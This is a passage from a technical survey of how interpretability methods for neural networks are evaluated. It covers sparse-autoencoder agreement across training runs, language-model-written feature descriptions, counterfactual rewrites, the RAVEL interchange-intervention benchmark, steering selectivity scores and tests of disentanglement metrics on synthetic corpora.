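Song and colleagues report about 0.80 on Pythia-160M for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* strongest latents for each input, and conclude that high consistency is attainable. Their figure is an average cosine, so it is not comparable with the 30 and 42 per cent, which are shares of latents above a cut-off. If 70 per cent of latents had partners with a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had partners at 0.38, the average would also be 0.80. They also used narrower dictionaries, which tend to agree more, and for each design they chose the settings with the highest agreement. *Stable and Steerable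 Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids confusion between averages and shares by reporting an average cosine, the share of latents with any close match, and the stricter share that Paulo and Belrose used.

Agreement has one clear advantage over orthogonality because random directions don't produce it. Two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions would have a PW-MCC of only about 0.15.

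### Which latents reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each latent in one run, how likely it was to reappear in another:

*p*ᵢ = (number of the 95 other runs with a direction whose cosine with *d*ᵢ is at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10 per cent, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs. Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. With more training, the unstable share fell to about 8 per cent and then levelled off. When the autoencoders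 were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights instead, the stable share collapsed.

Stability also depends on the design of the autoencoder. These are some of the results for GPT-2, all from autoencoders with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of *k* at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
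|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In these four rows, the dictionaries with the best reconstruction have the lowest agreement. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs. The findings may differ because PW-MCC counts every latent, and many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries were hardly ever active.

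In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in crowded regions of a dictionary were more likely to reappear across runs. They had expected isolated directions to be the ones that every run would find. They measured crowding in TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M as the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent is active.

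A latent in a crowded region could have a close match in another run only because more directions lie near it. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched latents were active. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. The second-best match was hardly correlated, so the matched latents do appear to be the same latent. A search for perpendicular directions would favour isolated latents, which are the least likely to reappear in another run.

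### Stability without truth, and truth without stability

Agreement between runs shows that a method's answer is repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Given the two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.6, principal component analysis returns their sum and difference every time, so the runs agree perfectly even though both coordinates mix both factors. Sparse autoencoders could also repeat an error across runs. Their training objective favours absorption, so different runs may well agree on an absorbed latent.

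Runs can also disagree with each other even when their dictionaries match the true features well. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 latents. The MCC between a dictionary and the true features was 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. They explain that with spare latents, several directions can match the same feature well, and different runs learn different ones. Part of the gap may also come from averaging, since the 0.95 includes only the 80 best-matching latents, while the 0.77 includes all 160. When they used too few latents, 80 for 800 features, MCC fell to 0.75 and PW-MCC to 0.60.

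Runs can also match on a group of features without matching on any one of them. In a simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, 80 features had generic directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 others lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently.

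Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents occupy a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and the subspace found in one run also fits the unstable latents from the other runs. A score that compares single directions counts these latents as disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

Published agreement figures are probably too high, because the studies usually change only the initial weights between runs. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues acknowledge makes the dictionaries easier to match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* varied the amount of data. By the same strict rule, for one design on Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2 per cent of its latents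 with one trained on 500 million, and a dictionary trained on 50 million shared 29 per cent. But sparse probing accuracy was already close to its final level at 5 million tokens.

Even those percentages may be too high, because the runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper prints as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different.

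### Should dictionaries have to agree?

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between training runs routinely. If latents change from run to run, other groups cannot replicate findings about individual latents, and researchers have to interpret the dictionary again after each run. Methods that use particular latents to steer a model or remove knowledge from it also assume that those latents are not just products of random initialisation.

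Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a complete or universal list of the model's features. On that view, disagreement between runs is less of a problem. Several of their unshared latents had accurate descriptions, including one that was active on definite articles and other common words in legal and formal language. A latent like this can be useful for exploring a model even if no other run finds it. Song and colleagues accept this for exploratory work but not for claims about causes or safety.

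Requiring agreement across seeds makes the most sense for claims about an individual latent, such as the claim that it is the model's representation of tense. If the latent disappears with a new seed, the claim needs revising, perhaps to one about a subspace. Agreement is less suitable as a quality score for whole dictionaries, because making the dictionary narrower or dropping rare features can raise it. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. A dictionary chosen for agreement alone might leave out rare concepts that matter.

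However, increasing agreement between runs doesn't have to make reconstruction much worse. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and another predicts from the description where it is active, tests whether the latent has a meaning that someone can put into words. The second model accepts or rejects each new passage. With equal weight for active and inactive passages, the score is

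½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

so guessing gives about 0.5. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent for their Pythia-160M dictionaries. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the latents scored above 0.80.

The procedure assumes that a latent with a predictive description carries a single factor. In a counterexample from Shin and Kim, one latent is active for a Dutch football club, a British warship and a hero of the Trojan War, all called Ajax. "Mentions of Ajax" describes the latent perfectly, but the latent mixes sport, naval history and mythology. Another responds to the number 21, whether on a player's shirt or in a count of deaths. One could call these latents clean detectors of a word or entangled mixtures of meanings. The interpretability score would be high in either case, so it can't be used to decide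 between them.

Descriptions can also score well when they are much too broad. Suppose 1 per cent of passages are legal texts, and a latent is active only on the tenth of those that are about leases. The description "legal texts" fits every active passage. Fewer than 1 per cent of inactive passages are legal texts, so the language model correctly rejects more than 99 per cent of a random sample of them. The score is above 0.99, although the latent is inactive on nine out of ten legal texts. Using inactive passages that resemble the active ones would expose the error.

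Conversely, a latent might carry one factor that is hard to name. Shin and Kim prompt the labelling model to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences have no clear common thread. A latent can get that label because it is incoherent or because the model missed the pattern.

The evidence on whether these scores track stability is mixed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, stable latents scored higher than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many stable latents as unstable ones had perfect scores. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. GPT-5 was 88 per cent accurate at classifying latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone. But scores can stay high even for dictionaries trained on a model with random weights, where stability collapses.

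*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives another reason for doubt. Training on more data steadily raised the share of reproducible latents, but interpretability scores sometimes fell. Choosing training activations that differed as much as possible raised these scores in 79 per cent of comparisons with random selection, but made reconstruction worse.

A more direct approach is to count how many meanings a latent has. Alshami and colleagues tried two ways to do this for image models. In the first, which comes from earlier work, they took the 15 images that activated a concept most strongly and had a model describe the relevant region of each in a short phrase. They then merged phrases with the same meaning and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution of meanings, which is low if one meaning dominates. A text version of this method would probably flag the "Ajax" latent.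 In the second, they instead represented the regions as vectors from a vision model and tested whether the vectors formed separate clusters.

Two of the sparse-autoencoder models had concepts that were among the most mixed when measured by phrases, but the least mixed when measured by clusters. The number of meanings counted therefore depends on how finely the describing model distinguishes them. Both measures correlated with people's judgements in a user study, the cluster measure somewhat more strongly.

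## Scores based on changing one attribute at a time

Most of the scores described so far measure how representations and labels vary together in a fixed collection of texts, so they are poor at separating concepts that usually occur together. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors trained to detect beards and neckties pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair such as moustaches.

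Correlations also don't show whether a model uses the information. Researchers therefore intervene by changing one attribute, in the input or in the activations, and measuring what else changes.

### Changing the input

In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) train a small probe to predict one factor, such as the hue of a picture, from a model's representation. They then change a different factor in the pictures, such as brightness, and measure how much the probe's error rises. If the representation keeps hue and brightness separate, the error should stay the same.

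The image model DINO came close to this ideal on hue, saturation and brightness, while two other image models had large increases in error for most pairs of factors. The results were not always symmetrical. In the model SimCLR, changing brightness increased the error of the saturation probe, but changing saturation hardly affected the brightness probe. A score based on the angle between the two factors' directions would not show this difference, because the angle is the same whichever factor is changed.

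As with leakage and purity, a good result means little if the representation contains no information about the factor. A large increase in error can also be legitimate. A picture with very little saturation is almost grey, so it has hardly any hue to detect, and some of the models did become worse at detecting hue as saturation fell.

Plachouras and colleagues tested only images and speech, where a program can change one attribute at a time. The equivalent for text is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one attribute. For example, "The chef praised the soup" and "The chef praises the soup" differ only in tense. A researcher can record the activation vectors for both sentences and apply a sentiment probe to them. If the probe's output differs, tense and sentiment overlap somewhere in the representation.

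A grammar can generate any number of such pairs, but for natural text someone has to write them, and researchers increasingly use a language model to do it. Automatic checks can catch the crudest failures. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a language model verifies that an edit replaces one value in one place and leaves the surrounding text alone. It rejects an edit that turns "48" into "48 of her closest friends", because this adds information. The new value must also stay within length limits. Checks like these suit names and numbers better than sentiment or formality, which depend on many words.

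### When a rewrite changes too much

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how much one attribute of a response affects its score from a reward model, which is a model that scores the responses of other language models. They told GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of a response and change nothing else, then examined what else changed. It usually reversed the sentiment, but it also corrected typing errors nearly every time.

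To detect such side effects, they had the model rewrite each text a second time, back to its original sentiment. If the rewrites had changed only sentiment, the reward scores should have returned to their original distribution, but in a test on a standard set of conversations, the scores did not.

The second rewrite also provides a correction. Reber and colleagues compare it with the first rewrite and leave the original out of the comparison. The same method would work with a probe in place of the reward model. Suppose a probe for formality responds to typing errors but not to sentiment:

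| Version | Sentiment | Typing errors | Formality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 0.2 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 0.7 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 0.7 |

The score rises by 0.5 from the original to the first rewrite, which suggests that formality and sentiment are entangled. The difference between the two rewrites is 0, which is correct.

The correction assumes that the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the intended change. If the rewriting model inserts exclamation marks only when it makes a text positive, the two rewrites still differ in punctuation and the correction fails. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions for the method to work, but don't argue that they always hold.

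*VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to find out how automated judges respond to irrelevant attributes of an answer. It separates accidental changes to the quality being judged from other unintended changes, and proves a bound on the error they cause. The method can still recover the subspace that reflects the irrelevant attribute if both kinds of unintended change are small compared with the intended change.

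A more basic difficulty is deciding what belongs to an attribute. In one of the published rewrites, GPT-4o turned the "worst movie" into the "best movie" but kept the statement that the reviewer had given it a 2 instead of a 1. In another, it reversed both the reviewer's opinion and what other people had said about the acting. Changing the rating would have made the first text coherent, but the rating could count as either part of the sentiment or a separate fact.

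Sentences that a language model generates may not be minimal pairs either. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) edited a model's knowledge of where the Louvre is, then generated counterparts to 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. The new sentences were similar in meaning to the originals but differed in other details as well as the location. A pair that differs in exactly one attribute may therefore include a sentence that the model would rarely produce.

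### Swapping part of one city for another

Changing the activations instead of the text avoids the need for rewriting. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind, with 6,828 entities of five types: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The evaluation generally uses only facts that the model gets right.

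Suppose a researcher believes that a certain subspace of the activation vector carries a city's country. The test for Paris, with Tokyo as the source of new values, goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation vector at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the country of Paris, and pause at the same layer.
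3. Replace the part of the Paris vector that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the Tokyo vector, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the model finish. If the subspace carries the country, the answer should change from France to Japan.
5. Make the same replacement in a prompt that asks which language people speak in Paris. The answer should still be French.

If the columns of a matrix *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the third step is

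*h*_new = *h*_Paris + *UU*ᵀ(*h*_Tokyo − *h*_Paris)

Huang and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that the new values come from a real sentence, whereas an arbitrary edit can set the activations to values that no text would produce.

The cause score is the share of replacements after which the model gives the second city's value for the target attribute. The isolation score is the share after which it keeps the first city's value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is their average:

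Disentanglement = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

An average of the cause and isolation scores near 0.5 is not evidence of disentanglement, because two useless edits can also reach it. Replacing the whole vector could at best change every answer, for a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Changing nothing gives a cause score of 0 and, if the model answers every unedited prompt correctly, an isolation score of 1. The RAVEL scores of 0.495 to 0.500 for the Pythia-160M dictionaries mentioned earlier are about what an edit with no effect would get.

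### The methods compared on Llama2-7B

In 2024, Huang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare several families of methods for finding the right subspace or latents in Llama2-7B. They tried every layer and reported the best result, in per cent:

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full representation | The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | Components that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
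| Sparse autoencoder | Latents that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | A subspace whose removal hides the attribute from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Differential Binary Masking (DBM) | Coordinates whose replacement changes the answer | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) | A subspace whose replacement changes the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DBM | As DBM, but trained to preserve other attributes too | 53.7 | 53.9 |
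| Multi-task DAS | As DAS, but trained to preserve other attributes too | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Only DAS and the two multi-task methods exceeded 50 per cent on both tests. The methods that learned from examples of successful replacements did best, which is unsurprising because their training resembled the test, although they had to generalise to unseen entities or prompts. The sparse autoencoder was at a further disadvantage because it does not reconstruct the vectors exactly, so passing activations through it can harm the answers even before any replacement.

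Both halves of the score are needed because replacing more dimensions generally raised the cause score but lowered the isolation score. Multi-task DAS achieved high scores while replacing only about 4 per cent of the dimensions. When the attribute was a city's country, the method's isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, although its cause score was already fairly high at layer 8.

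Country and language remained hard to separate for all five methods that learned from labels or replacements, as did latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Because the methods had different training objectives, Huang and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the model itself organises knowledge.

It may be sensible for a model to link related attributes. If Paris were in Japan, its main language might well be Japanese, and it could not be in Europe. An edit that moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe gets the highest possible score, although the resulting facts contradict each other. An imperfect isolation score may therefore mean that the model keeps its facts consistent.

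### Later uses of RAVEL

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar procedure to video and audio. It swaps latents between clips, then uses a classifier to check which attributes changed. For language models, *HyperDAS* (2025) adopted the cause and isolation scores to evaluate a method that uses a second network to find the subspace.

*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the RAVEL task for Gemma-2-2B. When the target was a city's country, replacing the full vector gave the predicted answer in at most about half of cases, while DAS was highly accurate in the middle layers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components did substantially better in a competition built on MIB. However, such flexible methods, like powerful probes, may construct the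 variable instead of finding it in the model.

RAVEL is part of SAEBench, so most of its recent uses are in comparisons of sparse autoencoders. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used it to check whether a sparse autoencoder still works after many of the language model's weights are removed. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which lets the number of active latents vary with the text, reported a cause score of 0.6, about twice that of other designs with similar sparsity. Jin and colleagues found that their method for reducing feature splitting and absorption left the RAVEL score about the same. Either those defects matter little for the attributes in RAVEL, or the score is not sensitive to them.

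Typical scores on Gemma-2-2B are now around 0.7. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for one set-up, with 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, averaged over five training runs. The models and dictionaries differ from those of 2024, so the increase from 48.6 per cent does not measure progress in sparse autoencoder design.

The average of the cause and isolation scores varies much less across random seeds than either score does. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* evaluated one dictionary of 65,000 latents five times with different seeds. The average was 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. For the average to be so stable, the isolation score must have fallen by almost exactly as much as the cause score rose from one run to another. The seed evidently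 changes the balance between the two scores, so a high cause score reported alone may be partly due to a lucky seed.

### High scores on four known concepts

RAVEL tests facts about named entities. Mueller and colleagues instead asked whether good scores on DCI and MCC predict the ability to control general properties of a sentence separately. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

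Because a grammar generates the sentences, researchers can set how strongly the concepts are correlated. Mueller and colleagues mostly varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science, from 0 to 1, by repeating more of the sentences that had both. They kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test set, so the correlation could not raise the score of a latent that had merged the two.

They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders, described earlier, were trained on middle-layer activations, and the sparse shift autoencoders on the differences between the final-layer activations of two sentences. In theory, training on differences lets sparse shift autoencoders identify the concepts that change between sentences even when those concepts are correlated.

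Ordinary linear probes had the highest MCC until the correlation reached about 0.9. Among the methods that need no labels, sparse shift and TopK autoencoders did best. The MCC of the sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady even when positive sentiment and science coincided completely, as the theory predicted.

On DCI, all the sparse autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. So most latents were related to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. The performance of k-sparse probes generally levelled off at about ten latents. The models' original activation vectors scored lower on disentanglement.

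From these results, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a latent would affect only one attribute. If a latent carries only tense, changing it should not affect sentiment, though it might not change tense enough, because other latents carry tense too.

The expectation depends on the disentanglement score being accurate, but the score may overstate disentanglement. The TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M keep 128 latents active, about 2.4 per cent of the total, which implies about 5,000 latents for four concepts. Joshi and colleagues found that adding latents can raise DCI disentanglement even when every latent is a mixture.

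### Steering one feature

For each value of each concept, such as "past" or "science", Mueller and colleagues chose the latent that correlated with it most strongly. They set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data, decoded the result, and added back the original reconstruction error so that any change would come only from the steering. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure the change in every value's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the value's probability.

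Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log-odds of value *j* when one steers the latent for value *i*. The two scores are

Selectivity of latent *i* = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

Independence of value *i* = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

In both sums, *j* covers only the values of other concepts. For example, the sums for "past" leave out "present", because steering "past" should make "present" less likely. Selectivity is high if a latent moves its own value much more than it moves unrelated ones. Independence is high if a value responds to its own latent much more than to the latents for unrelated values. Both ratios can exceed 1 because neither sum includes the intended effect, which is the numerator.

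For example, suppose steering "past" changes the log-odds as follows:

| Value | Change |
|---|---|
| Past | +3.0 |
| Active, passive | +0.5, −0.5 |
| Positive, neutral, negative | +0.5, −0.2, −0.3 |
| News, science, fantasy, other | −0.4, +1.0, −0.4, −0.2 |

The unrelated changes add up to 4.0 in absolute value, so selectivity is 3.0/4.0, or 0.75. These are the scores that Mueller and colleagues obtained, with averages followed by the best individual result in brackets:

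| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
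| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering moved the intended value in the expected direction but usually moved many others too. Mueller and colleagues conclude that selective control is possible for only some of the concepts. Correlated training data does not explain the problem, since several averages were higher with a correlation of 0.9 than with 0.1.

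The size of the problem is harder to judge, because each denominator is a sum over many values. For tense, there are nine values of other concepts. If a latent moved all of them as far as its target, selectivity would be 1/9, or 0.11. A selectivity of 0.29 therefore means the target moves about 2.6 times as far as the average unrelated value, and 0.84 means about 7.6 times. The sum also counts a shift in voice twice, once for "active" and once for "passive". The averages are well above what unselective latents would get, but far from what latents that moved only their targets would get.

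### Effects that add without being separate

Steering one latent might affect several concepts because latents interfere with each other inside the model. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two latents separately, added their effects on a value, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. They call two latents disjoint if the prediction is correct:

Δ(both) = Δ(first alone) + Δ(second alone)

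They tried five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. For "science" and "positive", the *R*² between predicted and actual changes was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every type of autoencoder and both models, so the latents hardly interacted.

This result is compatible with poor selectivity. Suppose that latent A raises the log-odds of "past" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, and that latent B raises them by 0.5 and 3. Steering both raises "past" by 2.5 and "positive" by 4, the sums of their separate effects, even though each latent affects both concepts. Mueller and colleagues therefore warn that the absence of interaction does not show that the concepts can be controlled separately. They suggest that training features to be perpendicular may not be enough to separate their effects.

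*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) found something similar with a different intervention. The model it studied sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the intervention made the model favour the experts associated with a concept. This steered the model strongly for two concepts, religion and money, and mainly promoted words for the chosen concept. For concepts with weaker steering, it also promoted words for other concepts. The overlap between two concepts' experts did not predict this leakage.

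A near-perfect *R*² is also less remarkable than it looks. Each layer in these models adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction added in the middle can reach the final layer even if no later layer responds to it. Because the probe on the final layer is linear, the effects of two directions add to the extent that the directions arrive unchanged. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the final layer, so there may be no layers between the steering and the probe, in which case the effects must add exactly.

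### Probe readings and steering strength

The same direct path affects the selectivity scores. If steering adds a direction *d* with strength *s*, and the probe for "positive" has weights *w*, the part that arrives unchanged shifts the probe's output by *s*(*w·d*). This shift is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Pythia-70M's activation vectors have 512 dimensions, so the average absolute cosine between random directions is about 0.035. If the latent's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the probe for its own value, and overlaps at random with nine other probes whose weight vectors have the same length, selectivity is 0.1/(9 × 0.035), or about 0.32. An average near 0.3 could therefore come from weak alignment with the target probe and chance overlap with the others. Scores for random directions would help to test this, but the published table doesn't include them.

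As with SCR and TPP, an effect on a probe need not change what the model writes. Mueller and colleagues checked on ordinary activations that each final-layer probe was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance for the others. But setting a latent to five times its highest activation moves the vector far outside the range they checked. They also printed a few examples of steered text, which suggest that the latents can affect the output. Steering Gemma towards science turned the opening of a fairy tale into a description of a girl with a congenital heart condition. When science and positive sentiment had coincided in training, the steered text also described the girl as brave.

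One remedy is to measure the finished text. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) has the steered model write a continuation, then has the same model read it without steering. The paper measures concepts in mathematics from the activations during that reading, so the added direction can affect the result only through the words.

That experiment also shows how much steering strength matters. On prompts unrelated to mathematics, moderate steering moved the intended concept in the right direction for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model and 36 of 53 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Strong steering against a concept, in texts about one of its subtopics, raised the readings for all concepts when it should have lowered the reading for that concept, and the target ranked only 62nd to 68th of 136. A selectivity score from such a setting would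 mostly measure a general disturbance.

It is unclear how much this applies to Mueller and colleagues' results. If the effects grew in proportion to strength, selectivity would be the same at every strength, because its numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor. The near-perfect additivity suggests that the effects were fairly regular over the tested range, but additivity concerns pairs of latents and does not establish proportionality. The published selectivity scores are for the highest strength only. Computing them at lower strengths would directly test whether selectivity depends on strength.

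### Features that detect and features that control

Another possible explanation is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong latents. They chose the latents that best detect a concept in the input, which may not be the ones that control it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured both roles in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

They start by translating a latent's direction into words. The last step of a language model converts an activation vector into a score for every token, and applying this step to the direction gives the 20 tokens that it favours most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly which are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, and find the token from the list that the model now ranks highest. If that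 token has rank *r* among |*V*| tokens and probability *p*, then

*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) *p*

and the output score is the increase in *P* caused by the amplification.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer. Input scores were high in the early layers and output scores were high in the late ones, but few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near 0. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair.

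The AxBench benchmark rates steered text on the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following. Removing latents with low output scores raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to another group's earlier results. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. If the filtered averages leave out concepts whose latents were removed, part of the gain may come from keeping easier concepts.

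Other work supports the distinction between detecting a concept and controlling it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined 24 families of concepts and found that steering can fail even when a concept is present in the activations. Steering worked when the concept lined up with the step that turns activations into word predictions. A measure of this alignment correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents that correlate most with a behaviour is not the best way to produce it. Latents with directions similar to a probe's often steered about as well, so including them may help when a concept is split across several latents.

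Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with latents chosen for control, using gradients to estimate which ones had the greatest influence on the final-layer probe. The intended effects were generally much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Choosing latents by gradient favours those with large effects on the target and does not penalise effects on anything else. Multi-task DAS did better than DAS on RAVEL because its training included such a penalty, and a similar penalty might improve the choice of latents for steering.

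Steering a single latent is also a demanding test when completeness is low. If about ten latents carry a concept, a combination of them might control it more cleanly than the best single latent, because their side effects could cancel. *MAxBench* (2026) partly addresses this by testing multidimensional representations of concepts with many values, comparing ten methods on six concepts and four models.

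### The choice of concepts

Like DCI, scores based on interventions depend on which concepts someone has listed. If steering "past" also made the text more formal, the selectivity score would not change, because Mueller and colleagues have no label for formality.

An edit's RAVEL score rises when the list includes more attributes that the edit does not affect. Suppose an edit meant to change a city's country always changes the country and language but none of the other four attributes. RAVEL gives it a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0.8, for an average of 0.9. If language were the only other attribute on the list, isolation would be 0 and the average 0.5. Adding unaffected attributes does not change steering selectivity, because the extra terms in its sum are zero, but adding any concept that the edit changes lowers it. Neither score can be compared between studies that use different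 lists, even if they test the same model and feature.

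## Tests of the scores against known answers and random baselines

Two tests can show whether a proxy score measures what it should. One is to compute it on data whose true factors are known and check whether better representations get higher scores. The other is to compute it where there is nothing to find, for example on a dictionary of random directions, and see how high the score still is.

### Sentences with known factors

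In 2021, Zhang and colleagues created two artificial corpora for an early attempt at the first kind of test on text. Each sentence in one corpus combines a year, a name, an occupation and a city, as in "In 2010, Anna was a baker in Paris". The 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and three templates produce 720,000 sentences. The other corpus uses the small grammar in which each part of speech is a factor, and has about 2.9 million sentences, such as "dogs really want small cats".

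They also tested six scores on codes built to be perfectly disentangled. The data were strings of four letters, each with 20 possible values. The code gave each letter its own latent and represented the 20 values by 20 random numbers between −1 and 1. This code got 100 per cent on three of the scores, but 81 on MIG, 66 on DCI and 5 on SAP. With two latents for each letter, the MIG score fell to 6.

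The MIG result probably comes from binning. Sorting 20 random numbers into 20 equal-width bins puts some of them in the same bin, and the latent then carries on average only about 82 per cent of the information about its letter. SAP is limited by its linear classifier, which can separate only the two values at the ends of the scale from all the others. Its accuracy is therefore about 10 per cent, 5 points above chance, so 0.05 may be the highest SAP a perfect code can get.

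Zhang and colleagues then trained a plain autoencoder and eight variational ones on each corpus, with five random starts for each. The average scores of the nine set-ups differed little compared with the variation between random starts, so none was clearly best. The ranking also depended on which of the six scores was used. One design that encourages sparse codes took seven of the 18 top-three places (three for each score) on the first corpus but only one on the second.

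On the second corpus, some scores ranked the ordinary variational autoencoder among the best set-ups, even though its training had failed and its latents contained at most about 0.01 nats of information about the sentence. It took three top-three places, as many as any other set-up.

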